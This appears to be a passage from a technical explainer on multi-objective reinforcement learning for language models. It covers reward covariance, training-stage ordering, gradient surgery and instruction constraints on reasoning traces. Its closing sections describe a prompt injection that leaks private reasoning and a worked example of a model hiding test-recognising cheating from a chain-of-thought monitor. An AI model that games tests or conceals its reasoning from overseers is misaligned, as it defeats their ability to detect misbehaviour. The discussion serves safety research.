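Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a condition for when training on a combined reward improves an individual objective. If s is the combined reward, rₘ is the reward for objective m, and η is the size of a small update, then:

change in average rₘ ≈ η × Cov(rₘ, s)

The covariance is computed over the model's own responses to each prompt, then averaged across prompts. For a pass-or-fail reward, the covariance on a prompt is positive when passing responses have a higher average combined reward than failing ones.

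Suppose 20% of responses are correct but break a constraint, 50% comply but are wrong, and 30% are neither correct nor compliant. If correctness earns 1 point and compliance earns 2, the correct responses score 1 and the other 80% average 1.25. Correctness therefore falls, even though it is rewarded. If compliance earns only 1 point, the other 80% average 0.63 and correctness rises. Whether correctness rises or falls can also change during a run, because the mix of responses changes as the model learns.

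Normalising two equally weighted rewards separately gives each a covariance of σ(1 + ρ) with its group's combined advantage, where σ is that reward's standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. Since ρ is never below −1, neither covariance can be negative, whatever the rewards' scales. Adding the rewards before normalising doesn't guarantee this. For example, if tool calls in the required format earned one point more for format but two points less for correctness, their totals would be one point lower, and training would make the format worse. Separate normalisation doesn't guarantee non-negative covariances with three or more rewards.

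The condition doesn't explain every decline. In Liu and colleagues' maths runs, correctness and length each earned 1 point, so a correct response totalled at least 1 and a wrong response at most 1. The covariance for correctness could not be negative, yet correctness fell early in training. A likely reason is that the formula lets the responses to each prompt change independently, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. On a problem the model always solves, only length varies, so the update favours shorter responses. This habit can carry over to problems that need longer reasoning. (Updates from different kinds of task can also conflict in this way, as the next section explains.)

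Lu and Jiang show that the condition still holds with GRPO's clipping if clipping removes only a small part of the update. They also use the condition to adjust the weights. Their method tracks the covariance between each reward and the clipped advantages, and raises a reward's weight when its covariance falls below a target. The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 each for brevity and clarity.

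The covariance method was compared with several older ways of combining objectives, on three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. With fixed and dynamic weights, some models quickly lost accuracy as their responses became shorter and clearer, while other methods preserved accuracy at the expense of the other objectives. The covariance method balanced the objectives better, though it was sometimes slightly less accurate than the most accurate alternative.

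The model also mattered, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three objectives under the same procedures that caused problems for the two Qwen2.5 models. Lu and Jiang's theory gives three possible reasons for these problems: a model may rarely produce the best response, the combined reward may barely separate that response from others, or the updates for different tokens may cancel out.

### Conflicts that normalisation cannot repair

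Suppose a user asks for the printer total with a comma as the thousands separator and also bans commas. Every response passes exactly one of these checks, so its rewards add up to 1. Adding the rewards before normalising therefore gives every rollout an advantage of 0. Normalising each reward first also gives 0, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites. Liu and colleagues present a group of this kind, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), as one where GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the rewards cancel. Unequal weights would only train the model to obey the instruction with the larger weight, and POLPO would have nothing to compare, so the only remedy is to correct the prompt.

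Length limits create a milder conflict. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 71% to 92% of the AIME responses exceeded 4,000 tokens before training. All three models were less accurate after GDPO training with that limit. In Jiang and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, correctness-only training reached 52.57% accuracy, while no method that also rewarded short responses exceeded 47.49%. Better normalisation recovered some of the lost accuracy, but a hard problem may need more text than the limit allows.

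A developer can tell these causes apart with a few extra runs. A run with the same data and settings that rewards only correctness shows how much the combined reward lowers accuracy. If loosening the limit closes most of that gap, the constraint was too strict. If accuracy stays low even though the model regularly samples correct, compliant responses, the advantage calculation is the more likely cause. If the model rarely samples such responses, there is little for a different formula to reinforce, and the model needs easier prompts or some fine-tuning first.

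## Mixing and ordering the training tasks

GRPO computes advantages by normalising rewards within each prompt, but all prompts update the same weights. Training on maths problems can therefore change how a model follows instructions or holds a conversation. The size of these side effects depends partly on the schedule. A mixed run draws prompts from every domain throughout training, while a sequential run finishes one domain before starting the next, as PARIF does with its two stages.

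Speed is one reason to train in sequence. A program can check a maths answer almost instantly, but running submitted code against tests is slow. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a team at NVIDIA found that checking one batch of code took 1,172 seconds, or 416 seconds once the checks could run alongside other work. In a mixed batch, the maths answers may have to wait for the code. Training in sequence also lets developers choose separate settings for each domain. The NVIDIA team capped some instruction-following responses at 8,000 tokens but allowed up to 48,000 for code. But a sequential run stops rewarding the earlier domains as it moves on, so the model may lose what it learned from them.

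### Mixed runs in practice

The OLMo 3 project trained a base model on several domains in one run and compared it with runs on single domains. Every domain improved in the combined run, but less than in its own run. The domains may not have interfered with each other, since a domain that fills only a quarter of each batch is expected to improve more slowly. If they did interfere, a gap would remain after both runs had used the same number of prompts from that domain. Domain scores can also miss other losses, such as the drop in answer quality during OLMo 3's later RLVR stage.

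JetBrains, which makes programming software, mixed tasks when training Mellum 2, a model with 12 billion parameters. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The team trained each on its own mix of about 260,000 prompts.

| Domain | Direct-answer version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23% | 28% |
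| Code | 22% | 22% |
| Instruction following | 19% | 21% |
| Tool use | 14% | 12% |
| Logic puzzles and similar tasks | 13% | 13% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 9% | 4% |

They kept the share of multiple-choice questions low because they had observed that too many can hurt instruction following, but they give no experiment to support this. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made multiple-choice questions about 55% of one mixed stage, and IFBench scores still rose. That stage lasted only about 70 steps, came straight after instruction training, and included 15% structured-output tasks. A large share of multiple-choice questions evidently isn't always harmful, but it might be in a longer run or with less instruction data.

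The table shows Mellum 2's scores before and after reinforcement learning. HarmBench measures how often a model gives a harmful response, so lower is better.

| Test | Direct-answer version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 69.3 → 75.8 | 69.1 → 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 29.9 → 41.7 | 20.0 → 58.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.9 → 37.2 | 75.1 → 69.9 |
| HarmBench | 8.4 → 23.1 | 12.2 → 20.6 |

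Maths and instruction following improved together in both versions. But the reasoning version lost five points on competitive programming, even though code made up 22% of its mix. Harmful responses also became more common, and none of the six domains covered refusing harmful requests. A mixed run can only reward the abilities that its prompts cover. Kojic and colleagues didn't train comparison models on single domains or with different shares of each domain, so their results don't show whether this mix was a good choice.

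### Mixed and sequential training compared

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a more controlled comparison of mixed and sequential training in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,500 maths problems and 7,500 chat prompts, using the same number of training steps for both methods. They based the maths reward on known answers and scored the chat responses with a learned reward model.

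Each score below is the average of three tests. WildBench, one of the chat tests, is scored from −100 to 100, so chat averages can be negative. "Surgery" refers to two ways of changing conflicting updates, which the next subsection explains.

| Training | Qwen, maths | Qwen, chat | Llama, maths | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
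| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mixed, global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Mixed, modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Qwen scored 61.3 in maths after training on maths alone and 47.9 in chat after training on chat alone. Neither sequence matched both scores, and ordinary mixing didn't either. Even when maths made up 90% of the mixed data, the model did worse in maths than the maths-only model.

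Cai and colleagues identify two problems with sequential training. The first is forgetting, since Qwen's chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0 when maths training followed chat training. The second is that an early stage can limit later learning. Qwen's chat score reached only 38.3 when chat training came after maths training. They link this to the entropy of the model's token probabilities. Maths training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it, so a model that started with maths had less variety to explore when it began learning to chat.

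They therefore recommend starting with domains that preserve entropy, such as chat, but this held for only one of their two models. Training on chat first worked slightly better for Qwen. For Llama, it almost eliminated the benefit of chat training, and the average over all the tests was 21.5, compared with 27.9 with maths first.

The length of each stage may matter as much as the order. In the runs above, each stage made two passes through its data. When Qwen made four passes through the chat data and then two through the maths data, it scored 61.6 in maths and 47.2 in chat, close to the best single-domain scores. Extending the maths stage to four passes reduced the chat score to 40.3. Continuing a late stage for too long can therefore hurt results even when the order is sensible.

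Adding instruction training as a third stage, after chat and maths, raised Qwen's instruction-following average from 24.4 to 39.2. Its maths score fell only slightly, from 60.4 to 59.9, but its chat score fell from 41.0 to 31.5. Testing only maths and instruction following would not have revealed the drop in chat.

Even the format reward affected how well maths scores held up in the next stage. With a reward for correct answers alone, scores rose well in the first stage and then fell sharply during chat training. Scores were more stable when the model earned the maths reward only if it also put its reasoning and response inside the required tags in the right order.

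### Modular Gradient Surgery

In a mixed run, the training program can compute a separate gradient for each domain. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, adding them can improve one domain and make another worse. An older method called gradient surgery, or PCGrad, removes the opposing parts before adding the gradients.

Modular Gradient Surgery does this separately within each part of the model:

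1. The program computes one gradient per domain from that domain's prompts in the batch.
2. It divides each gradient by module, such as the attention block or the feed-forward block in each layer.
3. For each module, it takes the dot product of two domains' gradients by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A negative total indicates a conflict.
4. If there is a conflict, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other.
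5. It adds the adjusted gradients and updates the weights.

If gᵢ and gⱼ are the two gradients for a module, the fourth step replaces gᵢ with:

gᵢ − ((gᵢ · gⱼ) / ‖gⱼ‖²) × gⱼ

Here gᵢ · gⱼ is the dot product and ‖gⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared entries in gⱼ. The program adjusts gⱼ in the same way, using the original gᵢ.

If a module has only two weights, and the maths gradient is (4, 0) and the chat gradient is (−1, 1), their dot product is −4, so they conflict. The ordinary sum is (3, 1), whose dot product with the chat gradient is −2, so a small update in that direction would make chat worse. Surgery changes the maths gradient to (2, 2) and the chat gradient to (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), which has a positive dot product with both original gradients, so a small update should improve both domains.

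Global surgery uses one dot product for the whole model, which can hide conflicts. Suppose a second module has gradients of (5, 0) and (1, 0), which agree, with a dot product of +5. The total for both modules is +1, so global surgery changes nothing and the first module's conflict remains. In other cases, a conflict in one module makes the total negative, so global surgery also changes modules that had no conflict. Cai and colleagues suggest that these unnecessary changes can hinder learning.

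Both kinds of surgery beat ordinary mixing by a wide margin in chat. Averaged over all tests, modular surgery gained 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Its advantage over global surgery was much smaller, at 0.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen. Llama's higher chat average with modular surgery came entirely from WildBench, since global surgery did better on the other two chat tests.

The team trained those models only on maths and chat. They also trained Llama on a mix of maths, chat and about 7,900 instruction-following prompts, rewarding it for the share of constraints it met.

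| Mixed training on three domains | Maths | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.0 | 22.9 | 25.4 |
| Global surgery | 35.8 | 24.2 | 31.1 |
| Modular surgery | 36.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 |

Here modular surgery had a clearer advantage in chat, while global surgery was about a point better at instruction following. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

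Gradient surgery adds little time, about 163 seconds in a 30-hour run, but it needs memory for a separate gradient per domain. A conflict between gradients in one batch may be noise, because each gradient comes from a small sample of prompts. Surgery also can't protect an ability that has no prompts in the mix, such as refusing harmful requests in Mellum 2's case.

### How one verifier affects later learning

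A training stage can make correct answers to another task so rare that GRPO later has little to learn from, even before any average score falls. Wei and colleagues call this support reshaping. They tested it by training models on maths and instruction following in both orders.

After instruction training, 33.6% of the maths prompts the team tracked had a mixture of right and wrong answers among 32 attempts, and 65.6% had only wrong ones. Within 20 steps of the switch to maths training, 47.7% had only right answers, 50.8% had only wrong ones, and 1.6% were still mixed. Maths training helped, but it left almost no prompts to provide a learning signal. The team followed this run for only those 20 steps, so it isn't clear whether more varied sampling could have restarted progress.

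In the reverse order, with instruction training after maths training, compliance rose but maths performance fell sharply. The team tried to limit this decline with a KL penalty. Weights of 0.04 and 0.08 only delayed it. A weight of 0.12 preserved most of the maths performance but gave the smallest gains in compliance.

Much of the change occurred at the start of the response. On AIME problems, first-token probabilities changed 10 to 107 times as much as those for tokens in the middle of a response. After instruction training, the most likely first token was "Answer", which the base models had given a probability of about 2% or less. The trained models solved more problems when forced to open with a step-by-step solution, so they had kept at least some of their ability.

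The team then tried to protect this way of starting by fine-tuning the model on 50 correct, step-by-step maths solutions before instruction training. With light fine-tuning, only 3% of responses opened with a direct answer after 70 steps, but all of them did by step 100. Training on maths examples only at the start was evidently not enough, although repeating such examples throughout instruction training might work better.

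Training a separate model on each task also shows how much improving one ability raises joint success. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B-Base on 290 MathIF prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. The last column is again correctness multiplied by compliance.

| Training | Correct | Full compliance | Joint success | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
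| Maths only | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Instructions only | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 16.2% |

Instruction training raised joint success more than maths training did, mostly because compliance rose by 18 points while correctness held steady. Neither model became much better at combining correctness and compliance than its separate scores would predict. Wei and colleagues' results show that both sequences can fail, but not that mixing would have done better, because they didn't include a mixed run.

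### Nemotron-Cascade's five stages

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about sequential training. They trained models with supervised fine-tuning and then five stages of reinforcement learning: human preferences, instruction following, maths, competitive programming, and software engineering. The table shows results for two of their three models, an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning and a 14-billion-parameter model that always reasons. ArenaHard uses a model judge to compare answers to general requests, and SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

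| Model and latest stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 21.2 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| 8B: preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 24.5 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| 8B: instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 40.5 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| 8B: maths | 87.0 | 92.1 | 40.4 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| 8B: programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 38.1 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
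| 8B: software | 87.9 | 90.2 | 40.8 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |
| 14B: fine-tuning | 76.9 | 69.8 | 24.3 | 81.1 | 63.1 | 34.5 |
| 14B: preferences | 93.1 | 56.2 | 25.6 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 38.8 |
| 14B: instructions | 90.2 | 81.3 | 40.4 | 82.3 | 72.7 | 38.4 |
| 14B: maths | 89.3 | 84.3 | 41.0 | 83.3 | 72.4 | 39.7 |
| 14B: programming | 89.8 | 81.8 | 41.0 | 83.5 | 74.8 | 39.6 |
| 14B: software | 89.5 | 81.9 | 41.7 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 43.1 |

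The stages after instruction training did little harm to instruction following. The 8B model ended within half a point of its earlier IFEval and IFBench scores while gaining about five points on AIME 2025. A separate 8B model that always reasons lost 2.8 points on AIME 2025 during instruction training, then gained 7.9 in the maths stage.

The team gives four reasons for expecting little forgetting:

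1. The model trains on responses it writes itself, so it keeps producing old behaviours that are still useful. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on a fixed set of responses, and old examples disappear unless the developer includes them again.
2. The reward encourages better outcomes without requiring an exact response, so the model has less reason to change habits that already work.
3. The rewards in different domains overlap. A response with less repetition, for example, is usually better in all of them.
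4. The team kept the prompts in different stages as distinct as possible and moved from general domains to specialised ones.

These reasons are plausible, but the team didn't test them separately. The first is also incomplete, because the model writes only maths solutions during maths training and so isn't rewarded for continuing to follow a word limit in a cover letter. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, Qwen lost some of its chat ability even though it was training on its own responses. NVIDIA's models had first learned all these domains through extensive fine-tuning, which may have made their abilities more robust than a base model's.

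Preference training caused the only large drop, lowering IFEval scores by 20.7 points for the 8B model in the table and 13.6 for the 14B model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training prompts that resemble IFEval's and a reward model that gives more reward for qualities people like than for strict compliance. This is the exception they allow for in their third reason, when similar prompts receive conflicting rewards. IFBench scores rose slightly in the same stage, but they were already so low that they had less room to fall.

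Preference training also raised the 8B model's LiveCodeBench score by more than ten points, although the preference data contained no programming problems. The team attributes the gain to shorter, less repetitive responses, which left more room to reach an answer within the token limit. They also left maths prompts out of this stage, after AIME 2025 performance fell by 2% in an early experiment that included them. A learned reward model can't score a maths solution as reliably as a program that checks it against the known answer, so those prompts were better saved for the maths stage.

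### Protecting quality during instruction training

The instruction stage had to restore compliance without undoing the preference training. For models that always reason, the reward combined a compliance check with the reward model from the previous stage:

- If the response passes the instruction verifier, the reward is 1 + sigmoid(z).
- Otherwise, the reward is 0.

Here z is the reward model's score, normalised across the group, and the sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two of four responses comply, with z at +1 for the better one and −1 for the worse one. The rewards are 1.73, 1.27, 0 and 0, which give advantages of +1.28, +0.68, −0.98 and −0.98. Training therefore still somewhat reinforces a poor response that complies. If all four comply, two with z at +1 and two with z at −1, the better two get advantages of +1 and the worse two get −1, so the update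 depends only on quality.

The team used a simpler approach for the 8B model that can switch reasoning off. They trained it to follow instructions only while reasoning was off, with rewards from the verifier alone, because they suspected this would make the model less likely to exploit the verifier. The model also learned to follow instructions with reasoning on, scoring 85.3 on IFEval in that mode. ArenaHard scores fell only slightly, by 2.1 points for this model and 2.9 for the 14B model trained with the combined reward.

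The evidence for the overall order is less detailed. The team reports much worse results when instruction training came before preference training, but gives no scores. Results were very similar with or without instruction training between preference training and maths. The team also tried putting maths and programming first, but later found that doing preference training first gave the maths stage a stronger starting point and reduced the steps it needed.

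*Nemotron-Cascade* is mainly evidence that one production recipe worked. The recipe changed the data, reward, length limit and number of steps between stages, and there is no mixed run on the same data to compare it with. Some of its success could therefore come from the starting models or the settings for each stage rather than from training in sequence.

### Moving preference training later

Three months later, in NVIDIA's next recipe, Yang and colleagues reversed the first two stages, starting with instruction following and then running the mixed stage of multiple-choice questions, tool use and structured output. Preference training came later, followed by training on long documents, programming and software engineering. Their model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

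They give two reasons for starting with instruction training. It can reduce the qualities people prefer in a response, and a later preference stage can restore them. Starting with it also produces a strong early checkpoint that can serve as a teacher later. The model scored 83.1 on IFBench after instruction training and 82.9 at the end of the recipe, so it seems to have lost very little of its ability to follow instructions.

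The preference stage had also changed, so this doesn't show that the earlier order was wrong. The first recipe ran that stage for about 800 steps with no KL penalty. The second used about 30 steps, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.03, and a larger reward model that reasons about pairs of responses before scoring them. Any of these changes could explain why the model still followed instructions. The team also found that running preference training both with and without reasoning significantly harmed instruction following, so they ran it only with reasoning.

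Their rule is to choose the order that causes the least harm between domains while training the most important domains thoroughly. They say no single order suits every model, because the best order depends on the model's behavior and the training tasks. The rule is sensible but doesn't determine the order in advance. A developer could try each stage briefly from the same checkpoint and measure its effect on the other domains before committing to a full sequence.

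The team trained on multiple-choice questions, tool use and structured output together because combining them caused no visible losses and their responses took similar amounts of time to generate and check. They kept long-document training separate because adding other domains to it lowered scores on unrelated tests.

Even this order didn't prevent all losses, so the team added a stage of on-policy distillation before preference training. The model writes a response, and a teacher chosen for that domain computes the probability of each token. The advantage of a token is:

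log(teacher's probability) − log(model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, so the update makes the token more likely. Each token gets its own signal, whereas GRPO uses one signal for the whole response. The teachers were earlier checkpoints from the same project. The maths teacher was the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning, because it was already strong at maths. In a maths-only test, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

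Distillation results depend heavily on the choice of teacher. When Wei and colleagues distilled a base model from a checkpoint that had finished instruction training, the base model's average accuracy on MATH-500 problems fell from 34.3% to 8.8%. Of four earlier checkpoints used as teachers, the one from step 40 produced the best instruction following, but only the one from step 20 improved maths. NVIDIA's approach does not need one checkpoint that is good at everything.

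### Checks after each stage

A developer who trains in sequence needs to run the same tests after every stage, with the same sampling settings and token limits. In a mixed run, the equivalent is to test saved checkpoints at regular intervals. The following checks cover the failures described above:

1. **Every domain, including those outside the training data.** The tests should include general chat and refusals, since Mellum 2's harmful responses increased while its maths and compliance improved.
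2. **Change from the best earlier checkpoint.** Small losses can add up. The ArenaHard score of NVIDIA's 8B model that always reasons fell from 89.9 to 86.3 and then to 84.0 over two stages.
3. **Noise.** Testing one checkpoint several times shows how much scores vary without further training. Wang and colleagues attribute many small changes to this variation and to their choice of checkpoints, but they don't say how large it is.
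4. **Room to learn the next task.** The developer can sample 16 or 32 responses per prompt from the next stage's data and count the prompts with only successes, only failures, or both. If few prompts have both, the next stage needs different prompts, more varied sampling or some fine-tuning first.
5. **How responses begin and how long they are.** A sudden rise in maths responses that open with "Answer" is an early warning that the model has stopped working through problems.
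6. **Joint success and answer quality.** Maths prompts with constraints measure the first, and a judge's ratings of compliant responses measure the second.

If a check finds a large drop in performance on one domain, the developer can return to the previous checkpoint and either shorten the stage or add some prompts from that domain. Keeping the best checkpoint for each domain also lets the developer use distillation to recover lost performance. To find out whether training in sequence is worthwhile, the developer needs to compare it with at least one mixed run that uses the same starting model and the same number of prompts from each domain.

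## Instructions about the reasoning trace

Instructions can apply to a model's reasoning, its final answer, or both, so the compliance verifier needs to know which part of the output each constraint covers. A student's request that the model reason in French so that she can follow the steps applies to the trace. A doctor's instruction not to repeat a patient's name applies to both the trace and the answer, while "use no commas" usually applies only to the answer. Checking the wrong part gives a wrong score, as happened when Claude's comma-free haiku failed because of commas in its reasoning.

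A reward based only on the final answer can't teach a model to follow instructions about the trace, because it favours following them only when that happens to improve the answer. Suppose the student's prompt, which asks for reasoning in French, produces eight rollouts, four with French traces and four with English ones. Two of the French rollouts and three of the English ones reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the French rollouts get an average advantage of −0.26 and the English ones +0.26. The update therefore makes French reasoning rarer. If both languages had led to the right answer equally often, both averages would be 0.

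### How well models control their traces

*ReasonIF* uses 300 questions from maths, science and common-sense tests to measure whether models follow instructions about their reasoning traces. Each question comes with one of six constraints on the trace: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capital letters, or avoid commas. The paper tests six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. It excludes closed models because the companies did not provide the full traces.

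For comparison, the team asked each model to write out its reasoning in the visible response and applied the same constraint there. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the response but only 15.6% in the trace. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, complied 78.7% of the time in the response and 25.0% in the trace. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capital letters.

Even some of the successes may be accidental. All six models scored above 27% on the language constraint, but 14 of its 52 prompts asked for English, so a model that always reasons in English would score 26.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%, which it could not have done by reasoning only in English. Models could also meet the word limits by accident, because the team set them so that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces would already be short enough.

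Models also followed the constraints less often on harder questions. Across the five source datasets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its trace compliance ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.86 for the large Qwen3 model. It stayed positive after the team controlled for reasoning length. But each correlation is based on only five points, and the datasets differ in subject as well as difficulty.

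Tests of untrained models in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) suggest that larger models aren't much better at controlling their traces. On IFEval, Qwen3's compliance in the answer rose from 70.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 89.9% at 14 billion, while compliance in the trace rose only from 33.9% to 38.2%. Two Phi-4 models also complied much less in the trace than in the answer.

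### Training on trace constraints

Wei and colleagues used ReasonIF to test the copies of Qwen3-8B-Base that they had trained separately on maths and on instructions. The last column is again the product of the two separate rates.

| Training | Correct | Trace complies | Both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| Maths only | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
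| Instructions only | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

Rewarding correct answers left trace compliance almost unchanged, as expected from the arithmetic above. Rewarding compliance raised it by 15 points, even though the training prompts came from IFBench's general training set. Correctness fell by about three points, but joint success rose. Each result again comes from a single training run, so the small differences may not replicate.

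*ReasonIF* tried supervised fine-tuning instead. It rewrote traces from GPT-OSS-20B to meet the constraints, using simple rules for changes such as capitalization, and using GPT-4o for translation and shortening. After training on 238 examples, the model's trace compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. A longer run with 715 more examples raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%. The test had only 300 questions, so the first drop in accuracy could be noise, but the total drop of nine points probably isn't.

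### Separate weights for the trace and the answer

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* aims to protect private information by training models to follow instructions in general. The team started with DeepSeek-R1's solutions to GSM8K problems and had another model rewrite each trace to fit an instruction, such as reasoning in bullet points, by elimination, or in the voice of Albert Einstein. They kept the original final answers. The smallest dataset had 1,000 examples with instructions about the trace only, and larger ones added instructions about the answer. None of the datasets contained privacy instructions.

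Training on the trace instructions made models worse at following instructions in the answer. The team therefore used two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a program can add to a model or remove. Their method, Staged Decoding, works as follows:

1. The model writes its trace with the adapter that gave the best trace compliance.
2. When the trace ends, the program removes that adapter and loads the one that gave the best answer compliance.
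3. The model writes its answer with the second adapter.

The table compares the untrained models with Staged Decoding. The first three columns come from MathIF without its GSM8K problems, with compliance measured per constraint. The last column comes from PasswordEval, where a model has confidential information that it may give only to users with the right password. The instructions forbid the model from repeating the password anywhere and from repeating the confidential information in the trace. The score is the share of checks without a leak.

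| Model | Trace compliance | Answer compliance | Correct maths answers | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.2 → 41.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 28.3 → 14.8 | 42.1 → 22.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.4 → 51.6 | 63.6 → 72.5 | 40.8 → 21.8 | 41.2 → 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 → 62.0 | 59.9 → 76.4 | 41.0 → 22.9 | 41.1 → 85.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2 → 53.1 | 73.0 → 82.6 | 45.0 → 28.0 | 41.2 → 93.1 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B | 30.3 → 45.4 | 38.8 → 45.7 | 34.9 → 19.6 | 27.1 → 51.7 |
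| Phi-4, 14B | 34.5 → 45.9 | 79.1 → 66.2 | 40.7 → 25.8 | 74.4 → 90.4 |

Privacy improved in every model except the smallest. It also improved in all six models on PEEP, a set of chatbot conversations that contain personal information. The program checks only for exact copies of the secrets, so a paraphrase would count as private.

Almost all of Qwen3-14B's improvement on PasswordEval came from the trace. Before training, its answers were already private in 99.9% of cases, but its traces were private in only 11.8%. With Staged Decoding, the figure for traces rose to 90.0%. If the privacy reward had checked only the answer, nearly every rollout would have received the full reward, so GRPO would have had almost nothing to learn from.

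Maths accuracy fell sharply for every model, by roughly 14 to 19 points. The trace adapter caused the drop. Qwen3-8B still solved 41.0% of the problems with only the answer adapter, but 16.6% with only the trace adapter. On PasswordEval, by contrast, Qwen3-14B gave the information to users with the right password 83.1% of the time, up from 73.3%.

The team attributes the loss in maths to an inherent trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, but their experiment can't establish this. They trained the trace adapters on a small set of rewritten solutions to school problems, then used a test that included olympiad and AIME problems. Fine-tuning on the same problems with the original traces would have shown how much of the loss came from the narrow data. The team acknowledges that overfitting probably contributed, and suggests that more data and joint reinforcement learning might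 reduce the loss.

### Arguments for rewarding trace compliance

Privacy is the strongest reason to train on the trace. Even when the trace is hidden from users, an attacker can place a malicious instruction in the model's input (a prompt injection) to make the model copy its reasoning into the answer. *Leaky Thoughts*, an earlier study by Green and colleagues (2025), demonstrated this attack and found that models broke explicit privacy instructions in their traces in 19% to 78% of cases.

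The language of a reasoning trace matters when someone needs to check it, and DeepSeek already rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. Shorter traces take less compute, and MathIF's results suggest they may also help models follow constraints in their answers. *ReasonIF* adds that structured traces are easier to audit. For example, if a model lists its steps and sources in JSON, a program can check each one.

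### Arguments against it

Developers also read traces to check whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought (the trace) can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But researchers worry that changes in training may make this monitoring less effective. Rewarding a model for what its trace contains could teach it to write a trace that scores well instead of one that reflects how it reached the answer.

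Suppose a programming problem is too hard for the model, but it can cheat by writing code that recognises the tests. Passing the tests earns 1 point, and a monitor deducts 1 point if the trace mentions cheating. A rollout earns 0 if it fails honestly or if it cheats and mentions it, but 1 if it cheats without mentioning it. Training therefore reinforces hidden cheating, and the trace becomes less useful for detecting it. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training against such a monitor can teach models to conceal misbehaviour. The paper uses supervised fine-tuning partly to avoid this risk.

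OpenAI now treats the ability to monitor models as part of its case for continuing to train them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of its guidelines is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitoring is likely to become a greater concern, since InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that it gets harder as models become more capable.

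OpenAI has also accidentally given language models used as graders access to the traces, in some of the training for its recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines the evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. This suggests that some exposure need not make traces harder to monitor, but it is weaker evidence about a reward designed to change what the trace contains.

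The risk probably depends on the constraint. A model can usually switch to French or avoid commas without leaving out reasoning. A tight word limit encourages it to omit steps, and a ban on mentioning certain subjects might remove information a monitor needs. But even constraints on style and format may carry some risk. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* cites a warning to this effect from Korbak and colleagues (2025) and says it is an open question how much pressure a trace can withstand.

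### Choosing what to score

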